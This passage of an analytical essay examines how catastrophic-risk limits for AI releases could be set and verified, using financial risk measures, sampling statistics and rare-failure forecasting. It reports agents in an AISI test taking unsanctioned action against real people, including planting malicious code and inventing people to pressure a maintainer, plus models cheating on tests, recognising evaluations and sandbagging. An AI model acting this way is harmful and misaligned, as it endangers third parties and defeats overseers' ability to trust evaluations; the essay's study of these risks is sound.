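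Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. But a regulator would need considerable expertise, because verifying that a company is under a risk limit means checking its risk estimates case by case, and perhaps producing independent ones.

The public has the strongest claim to decide, because it bears the risk, but it is harder to find out what the public would accept. British regulators have looked at the risks people take when they drive, but drivers choose to drive and benefit from the trip. American nuclear regulators held public consultations in the 1980s. Surveys are another option, but people may have no settled opinion about a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe, and those who do will disagree.

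The experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally opposed leaving the decision to companies alone or to governments alone. They expected conflicts of interest to affect the process and thought that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. The survey was conducted in late 2024 and 44% of those invited took part, so it is only a guide to informed opinion at the time.

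In bank regulation, the regulator fixes the measure, the tail level and the minimum period. The bank builds the model used to calculate the measure, and the supervisor has to approve the model. A reasonable equivalent for AI is that a public body could set α, B and the period after consulting the public, while the developer estimates the losses. Leaving α to the developer as a technical detail would be a mistake, because lowering it from 99% to 95% makes a $20bn limit five times looser for rare catastrophes.

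### When there are several releases

A limit on each release doesn't limit the total risk across releases, and VaR can miss the problem completely. Take two independent releases, each with a 0.6% chance of a $100bn loss and no other possible loss. Each has a 99% VaR of zero. The chance that at least one causes the loss is about 1.2%, which is more than 1%, so the pair has a 99% VaR of $100bn. CVaR at the same level reflects the risk even for a single release, at $60bn for each and about $100bn for the pair.

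The pair's CVaR is less than the $120bn sum because the two catastrophes are unlikely to happen together. If one flaw caused both, there would be a 0.6% chance of a $200bn loss, and CVaR would be the full $120bn. Releases from one developer often share a base model and safeguards, so assuming independence tends to understate the risk.

The Basel Committee found that estimated correlations between different kinds of loss were extremely unstable, particularly during crises, and that the benefits of diversification could disappear when banks most needed them. Its rules now average the bank's overall expected shortfall with the sum of the expected shortfalls for each type of risk. For the two AI releases, this average would be about $110bn. A gate for catastrophes could be stricter and use the sum alone, which the combined CVaR can never exceed.

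The same arithmetic applies across companies. Suppose ten developers each release a copy of the invented model, and the copies fail independently. Each developer stays within its own $20bn limit, with a CVaR of $10.9bn, but the ten releases together have a CVaR of about $100bn. Caputo and colleagues make the general point that society accepts the combined risk from all developers, while most discussion of risk management looks at one company at a time.

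A regulator could instead set a shared limit and divide it among developers. If the limit were $20bn, equal shares would give each of the ten developers $2bn. To fit, the invented release would have to cut the probability of its $100bn loss from 0.1% to about 0.01%. Subadditivity guarantees that the total stays within $20bn however the failures are linked. Equal shares are simple, but they give the same allowance to a model with a billion users as to one with a thousand. Companies could also multiply their shares by creating subsidiaries, unless each corporate group counted as one developer.

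An auction would give the allowance to the developers willing to pay the most for it. They would bid based on expected revenue, which is a poor guide to value for society, and the richest companies could buy up shares of the allowance to keep newcomers out.

A more precise method assigns each release its average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes for all releases combined. These contributions add up exactly to the total. In the pair above, each release contributes about $50bn. However, the amount assigned to a developer depends on its competitors. If one of the two releases is withdrawn, the other's contribution rises to $60bn, even though that release has not changed. The regulator would also need a model of how failures at different companies are linked. Fixed shares seem the better choice until such a model exists.

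Combined accounting, unlike separate gates, can handle cases where criminals could use either of two models for the same attack. Under separate gates, each developer can attribute the attack to the other's model, but a regulator that compares releasing both models with releasing neither would count it once.

### How a developer could tune the gate

A developer can make a failing release pass in several ways without making it safer. The invented release fails if the $100bn loss has a probability of 0.2%, because its CVaR is then $20.8bn, just over the limit.

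| Change | New CVaR |
|---|---|
| Lower the tail level from 99% to 98% | $10.5bn |
| Measure losses over a month instead of a year | $1.75bn |
| Split the release in two, each half with half the probability of each loss | $10.5bn for each half |

Fixing the tail level α in advance prevents a developer from adjusting it to suit a model's test results, provided that the developer publishes α and applies any revision only to models it has not yet tested. Reporting CVaR at several tail levels would help outsiders notice if the developer chose α because it gave a favorable result.

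A minimum period prevents a release from meeting the limit just because its losses are measured over a shorter time. Under Basel's rules, a bank may use a longer period than the minimum if it documents the reason and the supervisor approves, but it may not use a shorter one. If a regulator wants monthly figures, it can reduce the limit in proportion to the period. A $20bn annual limit would become $1.67bn a month, which the release would still fail to meet.

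Splitting is harder to prevent because it depends on what counts as a release. A developer could open a model to one region at a time, or issue a series of small updates. The limit should therefore apply to the combined total for each new release and everything the developer already has in use.

Labels can serve the same purpose as splitting. Before the financial crisis, whether an asset fell under the trading rules or the ordinary banking rules depended largely on whether the bank said it intended to trade it. Similar risks could require very different amounts of capital, so banks had a reason to pick the label that required less. The Basel Committee responded with a list of assets presumed to fall under the trading rules, strict limits on switching, and measures to stop banks from gaining by a switch. If an AI gate applied only to "general release", a developer could call the same release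 a preview or a research programme. Listing the kinds of access that count, based on who can use the model and for what, would close most of that loophole.

The assumptions inside the loss model leave more room for manoeuvre than any of these parameters. When the Basel Committee studied banks' own models, it found substantial differences in the capital requirements they produced. Several of its remedies would suit a release gate:

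- Banks must base their estimates on the most severe 12 months for their portfolio in a record that goes back at least to 2007. A developer could likewise have to assume capable, well-funded attackers instead of the typical misuse it sees.
- For a risk with too little data to model, a bank must propose a stress scenario. If the supervisor rejects it, the bank has to use the maximum possible loss. A developer that cannot defend its estimate for one route to catastrophe could have to use the worst case for that route.
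- The committee considered making a simpler, standard calculation the minimum for every bank. This would limit the most aggressive assumptions, but it could also weaken the incentive to build better models.

Swiss insurers must also work through scenarios that the supervisor chooses, as well as their own, and add the results to their required capital if their model leaves those risks out. They must publish the structure and assumptions of their models in enough detail for an outside expert to judge them, and senior management must sign the report. A regulator could ask the same of AI developers, with an exception for details that would help an attacker.

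## How much can a finite set of evaluations show about rare failures?

At tail level α, a sample of n independent outcomes contains only about n(1−α) tail observations. A thousand outcomes contain about ten at a tail level of 99% and about one at 99.9%. CVaR estimates depend almost entirely on these few observations, so even a large evaluation can be weak evidence. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026), which studies how to estimate CVaR without exposing any single record in the data, treats this count as the effective sample size. Each tail observation has a weight of about one divided by the count, so a single $100bn loss among ten adds about $10bn to the estimate.

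Suppose a developer could watch 1,000 independent copies of the hypothetical release for a year. It would estimate CVaR at the 99% level by averaging the ten worst losses, and the estimate would depend on how many copies happened to produce the $100bn loss.

| $100bn losses among 1,000 copies | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | At most $1bn |
| One | 37% | About $10.9bn |
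| Two | 18% | About $20.8bn |
| Three or more | 8% | About $30.7bn or more |

The true CVaR is $10.9bn, so the release is acceptable. More than a third of the time, the estimate misses nearly all of the risk, and about a quarter of the time it is high enough to block the release. Approving an unacceptable release is a more worrying mistake. If the $100bn loss has a probability of 0.2%, the true CVaR is $20.8bn and the release should fail, but there is a 41% chance that 1,000 copies produce at most one such loss, in which case the estimate is no higher than $10.9bn and the release passes.

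Larger samples reduce this error slowly. With 1,000 copies, the standard error of the estimate is about $9.9bn, nearly as large as the CVaR itself. Reducing the standard error to $1bn would take about 98,000 copies.

*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) gives a general version of this result. If the losses have a finite variance, the chance that the estimate is wrong by more than ε is at most:

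8 × exp(−c × n × (1−α)² × ε²)

The constant c depends on the loss distribution, which the developer doesn't know, but the formula still shows how the required sample grows. Halving the error takes four times as many observations. CVaR divides the average excess loss by 1−α, so moving from a 99% to a 99.9% tail level makes any error in that average count ten times as much, and keeping the same error in CVaR takes 100 times as many observations. Extreme losses can be common enough to make the variance infinite. If they are, but the average of the loss raised to the power 1.5 is still finite, halving the error takes 8 times as many observations and moving to the 99.9% level takes 1,000 times as many.

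### What a clean record can rule out

Developers hope to see no catastrophe at all in their evaluations, and usually don't. To find out how much risk such a record leaves open, let p be the chance of failure in each of n independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

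If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about 0.3%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The hypothetical release stays within the $20bn limit only if the probability of its $100bn loss is at most 0.192%. The same ceiling applies to the probability of any loss above $1bn, provided that no loss can exceed $100bn and the developer chose the $1bn figure before seeing any data. Showing with 95% confidence that a release is under this ceiling takes about 1,560 trials without such a loss, and each trial is a full year of release. If the industry made 50 comparable releases a year, it would need about 31 years to collect that many trials, and the results would describe a mix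 of models rather than the one awaiting a decision.

Even an acceptable release would probably fail this test. The hypothetical release has a 0.1% chance of the $100bn loss each year, so it would complete all 1,560 trials without that loss only 21% of the time. A larger test could allow some failures, but the developer would need roughly 10,800 trials, and would have to accept up to 13 losses of $100bn, to give the release an 80% chance of passing.

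Testing individual queries is much faster. Suppose users send a billion queries a year and one bad output is enough to cause the $100bn loss. The chance of a bad output per query then has to be below about 1.9 in a trillion, and showing that takes 1.6 trillion test queries without a bad output. At a tenth of a cent per query, the test would cost $1.6bn. If only one bad output in a million leads to the loss, 1.6 million clean queries are enough, but the test provides no evidence for the one-in-a-million figure.

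These calculations assume that the trials are independent, that test queries come from the same mix as real ones, that someone notices every bad output, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The query version also assumes that harm comes from single outputs, so it leaves out an attacker who pieces together a plan from many answers that each look harmless.

Both versions also need a known maximum loss. Suppose the release also has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $100,000bn loss, roughly a year of the world's economic output. That risk adds about $100bn to CVaR, but 1,560 trials would miss the loss 98% of the time. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* suggests that, at least for the private estimation it studies, no method can offer a guarantee for every distribution unless losses have a maximum or the tail is known to be well behaved.

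*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) makes the role of the maximum explicit. The paper tests whether problem-solving rules written by a language model do worse than the existing rules in the worst cases. Since a sample may contain none of the most severe cases, its upper bound on CVaR replaces the highest ε share of outcomes with the worst possible one. The size of ε comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample's distribution can be from the true one at every loss size at once. In the inequality's usual one-sided form:

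ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 trials and 95% confidence, ε is 3.9%. That covers the entire worst 1%, so the upper bound on CVaR is the maximum loss. The developer would need about 15,000 trials before the data lowered the bound at all, and about 407,000 trials, none with a loss above $1bn, to lower it to $20bn. The rule of three requires about 1/260 as many trials because it concerns only one loss size. The developer loses that advantage if it chooses the size after looking at the data.

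### What two tests in 2026 measured

Real evaluations of severe capabilities often include far fewer attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

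AISI obtained a second set of results by accident in July 2026, when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs.

An exact interval gives the range of underlying rates compatible with such counts. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end is the success rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

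| Result | Count | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview completes the attack | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Later version completes it | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| Unsanctioned action, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| Unsanctioned action, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| Unsanctioned action, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
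| Unsanctioned action, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The jump from 3 successes to 6 is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If both versions were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the later version would get six or more of those nine by chance 18% of the time. The 8.2% rate is also hard to interpret because it depends on how many runs each model got. With more runs of Mythos 5 and fewer of the others, it would have been higher.

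Like the rates in xAI's release criteria, these figures measure how often behaviours occur, not the losses they cause. AISI found no real-world harm from the incident, so each of the 122 runs counts as zero loss and the estimated CVaR is zero. By the rule of three, the chance of harm under those conditions could still be as high as 2.4% per run.

The behaviours provide information that the zero counts do not. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused. The expected loss from such behaviour depends partly on how likely a maintainer is to approve the code. AISI thinks harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, so that likelihood may not be small.

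### Why the evidence is thinner than the count

The intervals in the table are calculated as if every run were independent, but the runs in the July incident were not. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and reused them. Most of the unsanctioned actions belonged to a single sustained effort. The uncertainty around the 8.2% is therefore wider than the interval of 4.0% to 14.6%.

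READY, a procedure by Chatrath and colleagues for approving AI agents, sensibly counts repeated runs of the same task as one case. Evaluators also group cases that share a patient or a customer when they compute the bound. By that standard, ten attempts on one simulated network provide evidence about that network, but they count as only one case for a claim about corporate networks in general.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows the cost. If test cases come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ:

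effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a developer's 1,560 test cases consist of 78 scenarios, each reworded 20 times, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The cases then provide about as much information as 149 independent ones. If the model passes them all, its failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, whereas with 1,560 independent cases the limit would be about 0.19%. Rewording each scenario a million times would raise the effective number of cases only to 156, so the developer would need new scenarios to lower the limit much further.

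In large evaluations, another AI model usually decides whether each output is a failure, and it can make mistakes. In AISI's tests of whether models cheat in hacking exercises, an automated monitor flagged GPT-5.4 in 67 of 475 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The exact 95% interval for that rate is about 11% to 18%. But AISI treats the observed rate as a lower bound, since the monitor may have missed cases. If it caught two thirds of the cheating and made no false accusations, the true rate was about 21%, above the interval. The models' own answers could not replace the monitor, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

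If n trials show no failures but the judge catches only a share s of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). At s = 50%, the developer needs 3,120 clean trials instead of 1,560 to reach the same bound. More trials can therefore make up for a judge that misses failures at random, provided the developer knows roughly what share it misses, but they don't help with a kind of failure the judge never recognises. The developer can estimate s by planting known failures. If the judge catches all of 100 planted failures, s is at least 97% with 95% confidence, though only for failures similar to those planted.

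False alarms become a problem in very large evaluations. A judge that wrongly flags one output in a million would raise 1.6 million false alarms over 1.6 trillion queries. People or a better judge would have to check every alarm, because the developer needs to know whether any are real.

Kasirzadeh (2024) warns in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* that users' inputs after release may differ substantially from those used in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Red-teaming results also depend on the testers' skill and imagination, which attackers may exceed. Attackers choose their queries rather than drawing them at random, and one who finds the query in a billion that works can send it again and share it.

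If the developer can argue that no kind of query is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing, and ten times as many samples make up for the difference. Without such a limit, no number of samples is enough. *Hidden Tails* (2026) makes a similar point about data with missing outcomes, such as whether the applicants a bank turned down would have repaid. Its method needs an assumption about how much the hidden outcomes can differ from the visible ones to certify a limit on CVaR. Suppose a developer scores the harmfulness of each output from 0 to 1 and never sees 0.2% of the outputs, perhaps because they come from a stolen copy of the model. If all the unseen outputs scored 1, CVaR at the 99% level would be 0.2 even if every visible output scored 0.

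Tests can overstate or understate real-world risk. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made the attack easier than a real one. But the model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process, so a better-funded attacker might succeed more often than 3 times in 10. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that most assessments examine a model in isolation, although in use it may interact with other AI agents. Repeating the same test makes its result more precise but doesn't correct for these differences.

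These problems compound, raising the number of clean trials needed from 1,560 to about 330,000 if the trials are as correlated as the reworded scenarios, the judge catches half of all failures, and users make failure ten times as likely.

Models that recognise tests are the hardest case. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that some of Anthropic's models changed their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation, and that this may happen more often than researchers can detect. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities. If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those, the developer needs ten times as many trials to get the same evidence. If it recognises every test, further trials give no evidence about real use. The developer doesn't know what share of tests the model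 recognises, so it can't work out how many trials to add.

Making tests more realistic helps more than adding more tests. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts, though it doesn't expect realism alone to solve the problem. Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that thinks its victims are invented may do things it would not do to real people, and AISI can't yet tell how far the agent in the July incident believed its scenario was fictional.

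### The same limit in ultra-reliable software

Engineers outside AI met the same problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that statistical testing could not establish the failure rates that such systems needed. Aviation's limit, for example, is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. To show that a system meets this limit, by the rule of three, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers running side by side.

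Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. The first was to fit a model to the improvement in reliability as programmers find and fix faults, but they found that this would still require far too much testing. Their finding doesn't cover newer methods that extrapolate from small samples or search for failures where they are most likely. The second shortcut was redundancy. If two safeguards independently fail once in 1,000 attempts each, both fail together once in a million. But confirming that rate directly takes about three million trials without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't establish independence at such low rates and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak.

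This objection applies to AI developers that combine safeguards. A filter on users' requests and a monitor on the model's answers may both miss the same unfamiliar attack, especially if the developer trained them on similar examples. A developer that multiplies their separate failure rates could therefore claim a very low risk from modest tests.

AI developers have less stable evidence than the software engineers did, because AI systems and their test conditions change so often. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute restricted internet access, added live monitoring and revised its test design before resuming most of its evaluations in the autumn of 2026. The figure of 10 in 122 comes from tests under the old conditions. Similarly, a developer that updates a model after 1,000 clean trials can include them in the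 updated model's total only if it can show that the update didn't raise the risk.

### What prior beliefs can add

Before testing, a developer already knows how its model works, how earlier models behaved and which safeguards are in place. A Bayesian analysis expresses this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) took this approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They concluded that an assessor who has no initial view of a system, and has watched it run for a given time without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. An assessor can be very confident after a realistic amount of testing only if they were already very confident before it.

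The table shows the size of this effect for the invented release. It lists how many clean trials an assessor needs to be 95% sure that the yearly chance of the $100bn loss is at most 0.192%.

| Belief before the test | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 1,559 |
| 1% chance that the loss is impossible, otherwise as in the first row | 567 |
| 10% chance that it is impossible, otherwise as in the first row | 130 |
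| 50% chance that it is impossible, otherwise as in the first row | 18 |
| Even odds between a rate of 0.05% and a rate of 0.2% | 1,961 |

An assessor who starts with even odds that the catastrophe is impossible needs only 18 clean trials because of the shape of the prior. Nearly all the weight it gives to unsafe failure rates falls on high ones, such as 20% or 60%, which a handful of clean trials can dismiss. The dangerous possibility is a rate only slightly above the limit, which 18 trials can't distinguish from zero, but the prior gives it almost no weight. The assessor in the last row takes that possibility seriously and needs more trials than the rule of three requires.

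Bayesian reasoning rightly includes other evidence, and a gate that ignored that evidence would block almost every release. But the case for release then depends on the prior, which even experienced assessors can get wrong. AISI had allowed internet access in earlier hacking tests because it judged the risk acceptable. It also hadn't thought that models with alignment training clearly needed to be told not to deceive real people. It later admitted that it had not revisited its judgment quickly enough as models improved, and that the extent and severity of the agents' actions had surprised it.

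A developer could report how favourable the prior has to be for the release to pass, as READY does for its assumption about human reviewers. After 130 trials without a failure, for instance, the developer could state that its conclusion holds for anyone who, before the trials, saw at least a 10% chance that the catastrophe was impossible and otherwise had no view about the failure rate. A regulator who finds the 10% figure too generous could ask for the engineering evidence for it.

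## Can rare failures be forecast from smaller evaluations?

A test that records only whether a model failed misses how likely it was to fail. Two queries may both draw a refusal, even if one would draw a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the other almost never. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimate these probabilities and use them to predict failures too rare to appear in a small evaluation.

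One forecasting method starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a single query draws a specified harmful behaviour from a model. This probability is rarely zero, because language models' output is normally partly random. If a query has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, a single attempt will almost always look safe, but someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

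From the elicitation probabilities in an evaluation, the team forecasts three quantities for a larger number of queries, n:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour, if the model answers each query once.

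With elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the last of these is:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is tiny. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. For a release where a single harmful answer could lead to a catastrophe, aggregate risk matters most.

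### Extending the tail to more queries

An evaluation of 1,000 queries contains about one query from the worst 0.1%. A released model that receives a million queries will get about one from the worst 0.0001%, which the evaluation almost certainly missed. Jones and colleagues estimate how bad that query is by extrapolating from the worst queries in the evaluation.

They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

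ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. The double logarithm spreads out very small probabilities, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The team then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for ψ:

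Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting Q(n) back into a probability gives the forecast of worst-query risk:

forecast = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000). The exponent has shrunk from −6 to −4, a ratio of two thirds. On the fitted line, every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The worst query's forecast elicitation probability is therefore about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

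Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the evaluation. If the one-in-1,000 query's elicitation probability were about a third of its value in the example, the forecast for a million queries would drop from 6.5% to 1.3%. If it were three times that value, the forecast would rise to 20%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. One of its main theorems concerns the maximum of many independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum approaches one of only three shapes, whatever distribution the draws came from. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding x is:

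1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ exp(−(x − μ)/β) for large x

The logarithm of the right-hand side is −x/β + μ/β, a straight line in x. If the maximum of the individual scores follows a Gumbel distribution, the tail of those scores has the same form, so the ten highest scores should lie near such a line.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three shapes applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, where a model's average error falls predictably as developers use more computing power. Sending more queries and keeping the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so its results might improve in a similar way. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the line holds. For example, if no query could push the score above some maximum, the line would eventually overestimate the risk.

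The forecast assumes that the worst queries in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test, so it would underestimate the risk from a separate cluster of dangerous queries. Suppose one query in a million uses a trick that always works. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of containing no such query, in which case its ten highest scores would show no sign of the trick.

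### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, the team simulated deployments large enough to contain rare failures but small enough to measure. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a particular piece of information. The team divided these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the highest elicitation probability of any query in the simulated deployment.

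The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all Anthropic models from 2024 that are now several generations old. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence, instead of generating many answers to each query and counting the harmful ones. Measuring that probability takes a single pass through the model.

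Forecasts from the tail method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. Their average log error was 1.7, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the elicitation probabilities, had an average log error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

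The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but their average error was a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

Some of these misses matter less than they seem to because the probabilities were often tiny. A forecast of one in a trillion for a query whose true elicitation probability is one in a billion is too low by a factor of 1,000, but either probability would be negligible to a developer that expects 90,000 queries. If the same error applied to the average over a billion queries, the developer would expect almost no harmful answers when the true expected number was one.

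The other experiments gave mixed results. A log error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Log error, tail method | Log error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, specific harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, key word in that sentence | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

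The tail method has its largest advantage on behaviour frequency. In these tests, the team forecast how often queries would exceed a threshold that at most a handful of evaluation queries, and often none, had reached. The log-normal method was typically wrong by a factor of several thousand. Averaging the tail method's forecasts over many random evaluation sets halved the log error for the harmful key words, which suggests that much of the error came from which queries happened to be in a set. For worst-query risk, increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 also cut the average log error by about 0.7.

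The "misaligned choice" tests used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and self-copying by a model. The team varied the system prompt, which gives an assistant its role and standing instructions, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to pick the misaligned option. The errors in forecasting worst-query risk were small, but they roughly tripled, from 0.06 to 0.19, when no prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned option the likelier one, which is when a developer would need a forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may also differ from its behavior in open-ended tasks.

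A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The team generated 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key information in any wording. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, the forecasts of worst-query risk had an average log error of 0.17, a factor of 1.5. The forecasts predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest elicitation probability rose from below 50% in the evaluation to above 50% in the deployment.

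The simulated deployments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than their evaluations, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far because it takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but nobody can check the forecast without running about a billion queries. They also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same set, so the results don't cover users who behave differently from testers or attackers who adapt to the model.

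### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for each evaluation query, and measuring a small one by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a developer misses by skipping this sampling. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without any tricks to get around safeguards. For each request, they collected 10,000 random answers and one greedy answer, which a model produces by always picking the most likely next piece of text. Another AI model judged whether each answer was harmful.

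| Model | Requests answered harmfully, greedy output | At least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on greedy outputs but not after 10,000 samples per request. Judge errors could account for part of the increase in harmful answers found with more sampling. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never produced a harmful one. Angell and colleagues accept that such judges make mistakes.

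Their way of reducing the cost is importance sampling, an old technique for estimating the probability of rare events. Instead of sampling from the model under test, they sample from a related model that fails much more often, then weight each answer to correct for the difference. If p(x) is the probability that the model under test gives answer x, q(x) is the same probability for the failure-prone model, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is:

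estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability. Each answer x is sampled with probability q(x) and weighted by p(x)/q(x), so on average it contributes q(x) × p(x)/q(x) × h(x), which is p(x) × h(x). Summing this over all possible answers gives the probability that the model under test gives a harmful one. The q(x) terms cancel for every harmful answer only if the failure-prone model can produce every harmful answer that the model under test can.

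Suppose a query has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer from the model under test and a one-in-ten chance from the failure-prone model. If every harmful answer is exactly 1,000 times more likely under the failure-prone model, each gets a weight of 1/1,000. About 50 of 500 samples from the failure-prone model should be harmful, and 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the model under test instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

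In this ideal case, ordinary sampling would need about 1,000 times as many samples for the same precision. Angell and colleagues report a 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples. Real weights vary between answers, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all runs is correct, but a developer has only one run, and a typical run can give an estimate that is too low. This can happen when the failure-prone model almost never produces a type of harmful answer that the original model sometimes gives. Most runs will then miss that type entirely, while a rare run will include it with an enormous weight.

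The team checked its estimates against ordinary sampling with 10,000 answers per query, so it could confirm them only for failures that occur at least once every few thousand answers. Even then the comparison is rough, because ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18% for the true rate. The method's advantage over ordinary sampling was larger for rarer behaviours, which is encouraging, but estimates for those behaviours are also harder to confirm.

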